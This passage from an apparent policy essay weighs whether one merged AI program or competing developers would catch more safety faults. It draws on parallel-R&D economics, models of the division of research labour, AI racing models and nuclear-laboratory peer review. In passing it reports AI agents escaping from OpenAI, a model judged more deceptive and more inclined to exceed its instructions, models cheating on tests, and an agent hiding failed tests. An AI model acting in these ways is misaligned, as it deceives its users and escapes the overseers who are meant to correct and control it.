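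Savings on shared tools make it easier for the program to get its miss rate down to 10.4%. If merging lets it do 2.7 times as much searching as one developer, it can reach that rate even if each doubling of effort cuts misses by 37% instead of 48%.

Nobody has measured how much an AI developer's miss rate falls when its safety budget grows, and the answer could change which arrangement misses fewer faults. With a correlation of 0.4 and split budgets, if doubling the money removed only a tenth of the misses, the two developers would miss 11.9% of faults and the program 18%. If doubling removed 40% of the misses, the developers would miss 20% and the program 12%, so the developers would gain nothing by checking each other. Testing ordinary software brings diminishing returns, and if testing AI does too, that favors splitting the money.

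All these figures are for a program that spends its second budget on more of the same kind of search. It might do better to spend that budget on a different method.

### Several paths to one result

Economists studied this choice in the early Cold War, when the US Air Force had to decide how many competing aircraft designs to pay for. Richard Nelson worked on the problem at RAND, a research organization that advised the Air Force, and published his best-known article on it in 1961.

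Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells Nelson's main example. The Air Force wants a new fighter and can test a design by building a prototype, which costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design is good, in which case finishing the fighter takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, it takes another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the average total cost is $90 million and the average total time is 58 months.

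With two prototypes built at the same time, the chance that at least one is good rises from 40% to 64%, and the average time falls to 50.8 months. The average cost also falls, to $88 million, because the second prototype makes it less likely that the Air Force has to finish a bad design. If each month of delay also costs $1 million, three prototypes are best. Nelson concluded that people should be "wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

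Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. The Air Force could build one prototype, continue if it is good and otherwise start again, up to three times. This would cost only $80.4 million on average, but it would take 65.7 months. So parallel work is faster, and it is worth the extra money when success is valuable and delay is expensive.

Nelson's earlier RAND memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), recommends parallel projects most clearly when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, when nobody knows which option is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. AI safety meets the first two conditions, judging by Christiano's doubts about every current approach, but it meets the third only in part. Researchers can test a new method cheaply on a small model, but they may not learn whether it works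 on the most capable models without a large training run. That suggests trying many methods on small models and pooling resources for the few that work there.

A single organization can pursue several approaches at once. The American atomic bomb project supported five ways of producing material for a bomb, all under one authority. According to Scherer, the ranking of these methods by how promising they seemed changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, the centrifuge was one of the two favorites, but the project canceled the centrifuge production plant less than a year later.

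Competing companies may also pursue the wrong number of approaches. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses a simple model to argue that some duplication is worthwhile when success is uncertain, but that competition can produce too much of it. If four companies all test the same popular safety method, they fund four attempts but explore only one approach.

### How to divide the researchers

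Sensible people can all choose the same method. The philosopher Philip Kitcher shows how in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), where he imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a "very important molecule". They can study X-ray photographs or guess at the structure by building toy models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so everyone uses them, and they still haven't found the structure.

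In one version of his model, the chance that a method succeeds with n researchers is

p · (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people improve the odds. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both work. If there are N researchers, the best number to assign to the more promising method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

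For example, suppose there are 100 researchers, a better method with a 60% chance of success, a worse one with a 30% chance, and a k of 0.05. If everyone uses the better method, the chance of success is about 60%. The best split puts 57 researchers on the better method and 43 on the other, which raises the chance to 83%.

Under the same formula, a group with fewer than about 14 researchers should assign all of them to the better method. This gives pooling an unexpected advantage. Four companies with ten safety researchers each would all choose the better method, and even if they shared every result, they would succeed 52% of the time. One program with all 40 researchers should assign 13 of them to the other method and would succeed 59% of the time.

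Kitcher compares this ideal with what happens when researchers compete for a prize. Each person using a crowded method has a small chance of winning, so some switch to the less promising one. In the example with 100 researchers, nobody gains by switching once 72 are on the better method and 28 on the other. The chance of success is then 81%, close to the best possible, although nobody planned the split.

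A competitive AI industry could benefit in the same way if there were enough reward for finding a neglected safety method. But companies earn most of their money from capable products, and a safety method that doesn't improve the product may bring little beyond reputation.

Kitcher's prize-seekers also get stuck if a method needs many people before it shows results, because nobody gains by switching to it alone. A laboratory director who can move a whole team solves this problem. Separate companies can make such moves, as when a group left OpenAI to found Anthropic. The leaders of a single program could order one too, but they would lack the "unerring eye" for the merits of theories that Kitcher gives his ideal planner.

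In the model, splitting up is no longer best if a method needs the entire workforce to reach its full potential. It is then better to put everyone on the more promising method. This would favor one program for safety experiments that require most of the world's advanced computing power, but not for experiments that a dozen people can run on a small AI model.

### When it helps to share less

Even researchers who start with different approaches may abandon a good one too early. For decades, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid. A large study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on that idea nearly stopped. A few people stuck with the theory, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published strong evidence that bacteria were responsible.

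Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, studied how communication affects this kind of mistake. In his 2007 model, doctors choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. They don't know whether the new drug is slightly better or worse. In each round, every doctor gives the drug they prefer to 1,000 patients, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the doctors they talk to.

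If the doctors all talk to each other, a run of unlucky results with the new drug can lead the entire group to stop using it. They then collect no more evidence about it and never discover their mistake. If the doctors form a ring and each talks to only two neighbors, news of unlucky results spreads slowly, and somebody is more likely to keep testing the new drug. Doctors in a ring find the truth more often but take longer.

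This seems to favor separate developers over a program in which everyone sees the same results. However, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the model with other numbers and found that the benefit appears only in a narrow range of hard problems. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage is less than two percentage points if the new drug works 51% of the time, and it disappears at 52.5%.

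The ring's advantage also shrinks as the group grows. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original drugs, the ring always found the better drug, while the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, and the fully connected group took 20. A developer that has a few months to decide on a release can't wait 100 times as long for a gain of less than one percentage point.

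AI safety may fall within the range where sharing less helps, because the field has few leading developers, evidence on the newest AI models is scarce, and two training methods may differ only slightly in how often they produce a dangerous model. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities their simplified models describe. They also suggest two better remedies for hard problems, both of which let people share everything they learn. Some researchers can keep testing the less popular theory, and everyone can demand more data before rejecting a theory.

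In a related model, full sharing does better than the ring when people regularly try the option they think is worse. But whoever tries it risks a worse result, while everyone else benefits from what is learned. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, notes that individuals may therefore explore too little. A program's leaders could pay people to explore, while a company might leave exploration to its rivals.

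In the same review, Zollman accepts that diversity matters little on easy problems. He also cites several experiments in which groups solved search problems better when their members had less information about each other's attempts. The ring differs from commercial secrecy, though, because its doctors pass all their results to their neighbors, so a discovery eventually reaches everyone, unlike one that a company never publishes.

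### Diverse groups and expert groups

Lu Hong and Scott Page make a stronger claim for variety in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They argue that a team picked at random from a varied pool can outperform a team of the best individuals, because the best individuals tend to be similar. This would be a serious objection to a program that hired all the top safety researchers.

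Their evidence includes a computer simulation in which problem solvers look for the highest of 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random height. Each solver follows a rule of three numbers. A solver with the rule 12, 4, 5 checks the point 12 steps ahead and moves there if it is higher, then does the same with 4 steps and 5 steps, and repeats until none of the three checks finds a higher point. In a group, the next solver takes over from there.

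*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated the simulation with 1,000 random landscapes. Groups of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, and groups of the nine best reached 92.53. The random group did better 97.6% of the time. On one landscape, all nine top solvers had the numbers 4 and 12 in their rules, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

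Hong and Page also offered a theorem. It assumes that every solver sometimes gets stuck, but that wherever one is stuck short of the best answer, another can make progress. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson shows that the theorem is wrong as stated, because it needs an extra condition about ties, and argues that the corrected version is trivial.

Thompson's example has six solvers and unlimited copies of each. Fifty copies picked at random will almost certainly include all six kinds, and the assumptions guarantee that all six together find the answer. The best 50 of 10,000 random copies will all be copies of the single best solver, which sometimes gets stuck. The random group wins, but only because it includes the best solver as well as all the others. She points out that this has little to do with hiring people, who can't be copied and wouldn't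 all paint the same wall if asked to paint a house.

Thompson also ran the simulation with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These groups did worse than typical random groups, so she attributed the random groups' success to randomness rather than diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, a reply to Thompson, calls her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but her point about randomness valuable. Grim and colleagues say the missing condition is easy to add and that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones.

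Grim and colleagues object that on Hong and Page's random landscapes, success on one problem doesn't predict success on the next, so the "best" solvers are merely lucky. When they gave neighboring points similar heights, some solvers did well on one landscape after another, and groups of these experts usually beat diverse groups. Another replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models provide no reliable evidence of when it does.

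In some safety work, skill probably transfers from one system to another. Someone who has found security flaws in ten AI agents is a good choice to examine an eleventh, and this is a reason to gather such people in one place. Past success may be a poorer guide to who will find faults that nobody has yet imagined.

Good answers are also easier to recognize in these models than in safety work. Hong and Page's solvers can always tell which of two points is higher, and Kitcher's chemists know a correct structure when they find one. Safety researchers often can't tell whether a new training method has made an AI system honest or taught it to pass their tests. A varied group may propose better methods and still choose the wrong one. Hong and Page's solvers also share their work freely, which colleagues in one program could do more easily than employees of rival companies.

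### Teams of different AI models

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) apply these arguments to AI. They think major scientific advances are more likely to come from teams of diverse AI agents than from a single superintelligent one. A diverse team can search more widely and keep unpopular ideas alive for longer. Some members can also take risks while others check the evidence.

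They don't think a model can provide this variety by criticizing its own work. If its training data left out a certain chemical reaction, a copy asked to play devil's advocate usually won't know about it either. They make a similar point about mixture-of-experts models, whose "experts" train together toward a single goal and are likely to share blind spots.

Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to make agents differ, from least to most variety: adding randomness to a single model's answers, giving copies different roles, and using models with different data or designs. They ran no experiments, but the earlier studies of model errors roughly support that order. Errors were most correlated between repeated answers from one model, less correlated when one model had different instructions, and least correlated between model families, although the tasks differed.

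Their claim that models with different designs are far less likely to make the same errors is harder to reconcile with Goel and colleagues' doubts about whether designs such as Mamba add enough variety. Singer also helped write the 2019 paper that showed how easily experts can overtake a diverse group, and the newer paper doesn't specify which kind of problem AI teams will face.

The paper argues for many models, but these need not come from many companies. A single program could train them all and assign some to propose safety methods and others to attack those methods. Singer and Garzino Demo partly blame public leaderboards for the industry's focus on one best model. Leaderboards rank models individually, and the winner attracts customers and investment. A program without competitors would not face that pressure, but it would have to fund any variety in its team from its own budget.

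## How competition changes the effort spent on safety

Most of the examples so far assume that a developer tests its own system equally well with or without rivals. But competition could make it test less, because testing takes time, or more, because a reputation for safety attracts customers and staff. Either effect could matter more than the faults that rivals find in each other's systems, since even a small rise in the share of faults a developer misses in its own system can cancel the benefit of a limited cross-check.

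### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the harmful effect. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

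A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping safety precautions. When µ is 1, the most skilled team possible ties with the least skilled team if the first takes every precaution and the second takes none.

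Suppose two teams with a hostility of 1 compete at µ = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each then chooses a safety level of 0.5, which makes the chance of disaster 50%. If one team lowered its level to 0.49, its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point. A win is worth 0.5 and a loss is worth nothing, so this would raise its expected payoff by 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins would now be one percentage point more likely to end in disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The two effects cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level.

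With n teams, the same reasoning gives

safety level = µ / (e · n), or 1 if that is smaller

Four hostile teams would each choose a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster would be 75%. Each team would win only a quarter of the time, so it would have less to lose than in a race with fewer teams if it made its own AI more dangerous.

The result is different if the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose A has a capability of 0.8 and B has 0.5. B would score 0.5 if it took no precautions, so with a hostility of 1, A limits its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With a hostility of 0.5, A can raise its safety level to 0.6. B would still rather let A win, because a 60% chance of a success that B values at one half is as good for B as any win it could get. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by the hostility,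 up to a maximum of 1.

The table gives the chance of disaster at µ = 1, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |

More teams and more hostility both raise the risk in this model, and the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. The one exception is that adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With the relative importance of skill set at µ = 5 and hostility at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.25% with four, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat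 three others than one. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that encouraging mergers would usually be the most helpful change to the number of teams.

Companies can also make losing less painful without merging. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to companies that promise in advance to give away much of any enormous profit, which leaves them less to compete for.

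The percentages depend heavily on µ. At µ = 4, even four hostile teams would take full precautions if no team knew any team's capability, including its own. So it matters a lot how much time a developer actually saves by skipping safety work.

The model also can't show whether one program would catch more errors. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, which the model assumes removes all risk. Disasters in the model therefore happen only when teams knowingly take chances. The model leaves out faults that a careful developer never thought to look for but a rival might find.

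### Sharing faults without sharing capabilities

Rivals need access to each other's systems to check them, but in the model the danger rises when teams learn each other's capabilities. A company that tests a competitor's unreleased system for faults will also learn how good it is. If the system is impressive, the company may rush its own.

Some warnings reveal little about what a developer's model can do. A developer could tell its rivals that its grader was marking down work reports that mentioned failed tests, and explain how to look for the same problem, without revealing how well its model writes software. It would be much harder to describe OpenAI's July breach in useful detail without revealing how good the model was at hacking. The most serious faults will often present this difficulty, because a fault usually does serious damage only if the model is capable.

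An intermediary with access to the whole model could help by sharing only a description of any fault it finds and a test for it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess how models are trained. An evaluator that worked inside several companies could also pass warnings between them if its confidentiality agreements allowed it.

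Companies can't hold each other to a slowdown they can't observe. The economists Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, according to Gan (2026) in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Gan's own model distinguishes between knowing that a rival is ahead and being able to use the findings that put it ahead. In the model, three companies each decide how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The company that finishes first has the best chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all three stand to gain. Each company therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all three would slow to the pace they would have chosen together.

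Gan acknowledges that real publication falls short of this. Companies release findings late and keep some private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Partial publication might be worse than publishing everything or nothing, since a company that announces an impressive result but keeps the method secret tells its rivals only that they are behind.

In Gan's main example, the three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. Requiring every company to raise safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25% would lower it only to 53.6%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted the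 strength of the competition until it produced that speed. The example is therefore no evidence that companies are racing this hard, but it does show that, if they are, a rule on speed could reduce the risk far more than a rule on safety's share of computing power.

### How rivals can raise each other's standards

Forethought describes an opposite effect, in which competition leads to "races to the top". Besides scrutinizing each other's systems, competitors may publish technical safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. They may also build safer products, to the extent that customers want them and can tell the difference.

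Customers often can't tell which AI product is safer. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how this kind of problem affects a market, with used cars as his example. If buyers can't distinguish a good car from a bad one, they won't pay extra for a good one, so its owner has little reason to sell it. A company choosing an AI agent has a similar problem. If one agent reports that three tests failed and another hides the failures, the second may seem to do better work.

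Even well-informed customers may not demand enough safety. A bank has good reason to avoid an agent that leaks its clients' data. But it has much less reason to pay for protection against a small chance that the same model will help somebody start a pandemic, because most of the people who would suffer aren't customers of the bank or the developer.

Public tests can help with the first problem. Gray Swan's cheating rates, for example, give buyers a comparison they could hardly make themselves. But publishing results doesn't always change the product. OpenAI's guessing rate rose in GPT-6.2 Astra even though Artificial Analysis publishes that rate.

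Recruits may be better judges of a company's safety work than customers. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is an executive's account of his own strategy, but it is plausible, because skilled AI researchers can judge such work far better than most customers can. Competition for recruits could also favor practices that look good to researchers over dull but effective ones.

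Amodei admits that the strategy conflicts with itself. A leading company can do more to raise its competitors' safety standards, but taking the lead also speeds up the whole field.

A developer's expectations about its rivals can affect its safety effort as much as its own preferences do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simple game in which each of two developers either always or never works safely. Two safe developers earn 59 points each. A reckless developer facing a safe one earns 121.6, unless an accident wipes out its earnings. If the chance of an accident is below 51.5%, being reckless earns more on average whatever the other developer does, and above 92.1% being safe does. In between, each does best by copying the other, so two safe developers will stay safe and two reckless ones will stay reckless. In that middle range,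 a credible promise by one developer to work safely could change what both do, but below 51.5% working safely would only give the rival an advantage.

### Shorter tests and a canceled release

Some evidence from the companies fits the racing model. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its next model, o3. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, and one of them said they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

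It is usually harder to prove that a developer rushed safety testing because of a particular rival. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual conference for software developers. The Washington Post later reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests into one week to meet the launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. The date suggests that OpenAI had Google in mind, but it could have had other reasons to hurry.

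Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check first that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even with these conditions, a less careful developer can influence what OpenAI requires of itself.

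In September 2026, however, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more inclined to exceed its instructions, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

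OpenAI's cancelled release shows that a leading company can hold back a finished model while its rivals keep selling theirs. Doing so may also set the company back less than the racing model implies, since the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests. However, customers would probably have noticed an agent that deceived them and exceeded its instructions, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel the release. The breach in July had also drawn unusual attention to the company. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

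### The calls to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow the growth of AI models' capabilities. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that the agents that escaped from OpenAI could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

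His plan had three steps. The leading companies would let in outside evaluators, those in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day that the industry should slow down and said his company would give evaluators access too (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Musk also agreed, although his company sells data center capacity to Anthropic and so has an interest in good relations with it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*).

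OpenAI's promise is the clearest recent case of one developer's example raising another's standard. But using evaluators does little to hurt a company's position in the race. Slowing down hurts it much more, and Anthropic offered to do that only as part of an agreement. Gan's model suggests why. When one company slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow down too, but not to that pace. The company therefore gives up some of its chance of winning the race for a fraction of the safety that a common rule would bring.

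A coordinated slowdown also appeals to whoever is ahead. Amodei wrote that it would let companies spend time on safety work without giving up commercial advantage. His critics objected to preserving that advantage. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. These objections are a reason to have someone other than the leading company write the rule, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary, since a company can benefit from a good rule.

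The US government has not written one. Two days after the essay appeared, President Trump dismissed the fears about AI as "a hoax," Claims Journal reported. The White House accord later that month covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It has no penalties or speed limit, so in Gan's model it wouldn't slow the race, although its audits could still make each company's work safer. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In November Amodei proposed a law with its own speed limits.

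Mills (2026), citing more than two dozen sources, reported in *Scoop* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Researchers told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. The sources are anonymous, and we can't tell from their number how common these views are.

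OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even against its own interests, and that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

Some employees of AI companies want to reserve the most powerful models for internal use. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but a company could still use such a model to build the next one. Customers couldn't compare it with other models, and rivals couldn't buy access to test it, so the company would face much less pressure to be safe while still being under pressure to move fast.

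In October Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies, arguing in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026) that their safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also says each American company believes it must win the race because only it will use the technology morally. If he is right about that, good intentions make the race worse because, in the model's terms, each company's confidence in its own morals makes it more hostile to its rivals' success.

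Employees who leave put pressure on a company through the same labor market that Amodei relies on. But the people most willing to leave may be the best at finding faults, and Bengio accepts that staff inside have far more information and resources than the public. A mass departure could therefore leave the companies' models less well tested, unless it persuaded the companies to slow down. Those who left could work at Bengio's LawZero, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million, but they would lose access to the most capable models.

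### How much racing one Western program would remove

In Gan's model, a merged program with no outside competitor would choose the slower pace of the common rule, because it would bear all the danger it created and have no reason to race. A merged Western program would still compete with China. Even Amodei opposes a halt to AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian countries must not build powerful AI first.

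The racing model gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose three Western developers and one Chinese developer all know each other's capabilities, with µ = 1 and a hostility of 1. Merging the three Western developers lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 67%. But a merger might turn a commercial contest into one between governments. If that raised hostility from 0.5 to 1, the merger would increase the chance of disaster from 61% to 67%.

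A merger could also lengthen the West's lead, and in the model a leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. Forethought likewise argues that if pooled computing power speeds up American development, the United States can go more slowly later, when the systems become dangerous.

A longer lead improves safety only if the program uses it to slow down. Forethought notes that a government that justifies the merger as a way to beat China may find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time, even with that lead. China might respond by merging its own developers, or by trying to hold back the American program, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

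Some rivalry would also remain inside the program, where teams might compete for computing power, promotion or the honor of building the system that gets used. They would presumably be less hostile to each other than companies are, since they share an employer and would benefit from each other's success. But they would usually know how far ahead the other teams were. For four teams with that knowledge and a hostility of 0.25, the racing model gives a 39% chance of disaster, about half the figure for four fully hostile companies. The program's leaders could lower that risk further by setting one timetable for all the teams.

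A law that limited the speed of every American developer would remove much of the same pressure without a merger. Forethought thinks this kind of regulation is fairly feasible, so one program might reduce racing only a little compared with several well-regulated ones. The companies can't easily agree on a limit themselves because, as Amodei notes, some forms of coordination would face legal obstacles without government support. The government doesn't currently provide that support, but the same politics would also shape a consolidated program. A government that won't slow private companies for fear of losing to China might well set a tight deadline for its own program.

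## Separate teams under one authority, and other arrangements in between

A government that took over AI development could run two laboratories with different methods and require each to check the other. The United States has done this with nuclear weapons since 1952, and physicists have done something similar with large detectors. Other arrangements, such as Bengio's network of labs or a standards body that several companies share, connect developers that remain separate.

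### Why Los Alamos got a rival

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, the physicist Edward Teller wanted the US to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb. He thought Los Alamos wasn't working hard enough on one, so he lobbied for a second laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, resisted until the Air Force backed the idea in late 1951, according to Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998). The new laboratory opened in Livermore, California, in September 1952 with a staff of 123.

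The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) gives a further reason for creating a second laboratory: to explore designs that Los Alamos had neglected and reduce the risk of groupthink and blind spots. The study came out six decades later and may make the decision sound more like a safety measure than it was. But Livermore did have instructions to work on deliberately different designs.

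Livermore's first few designs failed. One test in 1953 was so weak that it only bent the tower holding the bomb. By the end of the 1960s, most of the warheads in the US strategic arsenal were Livermore designs. A government that wants real variety may have to tolerate early failures, which is easier with weapons tests in a desert than with an unfamiliar kind of AI system.

The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. These led to smaller warheads and safer ones, such as those with explosives less likely to go off in an accident. The laboratories reviewed each other's work less often, because they could explode a design to find out whether it worked. The US carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992.

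In the best-known review from this period, Los Alamos showed that a Livermore idea for a laser powered by a nuclear bomb would not work. Teller had promoted the laser as a defense against missiles. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons program, thought Teller was exaggerating its progress and drafted a letter to the White House science adviser to correct him, but Livermore's director wouldn't let him send it. Los Alamos had its own director, so it didn't need Livermore's permission to report its findings.

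The laboratories were never fully independent, since the same agency funded them and the University of California managed them. *Warhead politics*, a thesis by Francis (1995), attributes their different approaches partly to Livermore's position as the "second lab", congressional support for competition, and an informal rule against duplicating work. The rivalry also caused lasting resentment. *Washington Monthly* reports that historians think the rivalry was probably worthwhile because it sped up the hydrogen bomb. That effect seems doubtful, since Los Alamos tested the first hydrogen bomb only two months after Livermore opened.

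### Checking without nuclear tests

The US stopped nuclear testing in 1992, which put the laboratories in a position more like that of AI developers. The laboratories could no longer find out for certain whether a warhead would work, and had to rely on old test data, computer simulations and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion.

This made the differences between the laboratories more useful. Los Alamos and Livermore use different simulation software and different models of how plutonium behaves under pressure. If they get similar answers anyway, both have more confidence in the result, and if not, they look for the reason. The National Academies credit this process with settling some long-standing disagreements about plutonium.

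The most thorough check began in 1996, when two teams independently spent more than a year examining every part of the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The laboratories did not continue this practice because people found smaller, less formal reviews easier. In 2008 the two directors and the government agency above them set up the present system, in which a team from each laboratory assesses the other's weapons. Each team uses its own methods and reports directly to the director who requested the assessment.

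*The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes how this works at Los Alamos. Four teams from Livermore assess one type of bomb and three types of warhead. They give Los Alamos's technical staff a preliminary report in April and brief the director in August. A "red team" also challenges the laboratory's own assessments. Its members come from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, a third laboratory that makes the non-nuclear parts.

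By September 30 the director must send the secretaries of energy and defense a letter summarizing the red team's and the Livermore teams' findings. The letter then goes to the president, who must forward it to Congress by March 15. According to the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, nobody can change the letter's specifics once it has left the laboratory. The director could still play down a criticism in the summary, but he can't legally leave out the reviewers' findings altogether.

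### What the National Academies found

The committee concluded that peer review at all three laboratories was mostly healthy. Each laboratory takes part in about 800 reviews a year, about half of which involve only its own staff. The committee warned that a panel of only insiders may be too close to the work to notice subtle weaknesses.

At Sandia, for example, several in-house reviews missed a mathematical error in a safety signal for a warhead's arming and firing system. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had never worked on weapons systems found it. In another case, someone who knew about nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both Los Alamos and Livermore adopted it. These outsiders may have helped more because of their different experience than because of competition.

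Sandia has no American counterpart with the same range of expertise. The committee found that Sandia's reviews of parts and subsystems only occasionally included outside experts, and urged it to use more of them. This suggests that a laboratory without a counterpart relies more on its own staff, although Sandia also has less need for reviewers because it can still test most of what it makes.

Few reviews had led to a major change of course. The National Academies suggest that this is partly because the designers are good at their jobs and partly because they find many of their own mistakes while preparing for a review. AI developers might benefit in the same way from having to explain a grader or a training method to a skeptical rival, even if the rival found nothing.

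The committee looked for problems that review had missed and found no clear cases. This is only weak evidence that the reviews catch everything, because without nuclear tests, a fault that both laboratories missed could remain hidden indefinitely.

Some problems remained after reviewers had found them. In one case the review didn't persuade a production team to spend money on a fix. In others, the Air Force or Navy didn't adopt the recommendations, perhaps because of cost or other priorities. Putting both teams under one government makes access easier but doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed.

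How reviewers deliver criticism also matters. In a competition to design a new warhead, the government had each team criticize the other's design in a large meeting with officials from the agencies that would choose the winner. Both designs improved, but the laboratories came to resent and mistrust the government, and still did in 2015. The yearly assessments have caused less trouble because the reviewers report privately to a director and no funding depends on the result. An AI program could similarly let engineers answer a criticism before it reaches the people who allocate computing power.

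The National Academies recommended that Los Alamos and Livermore keep separate design teams with different methods. Some observers worried that the laboratories were becoming too similar, because staff moved between them and the government encouraged them to share software.

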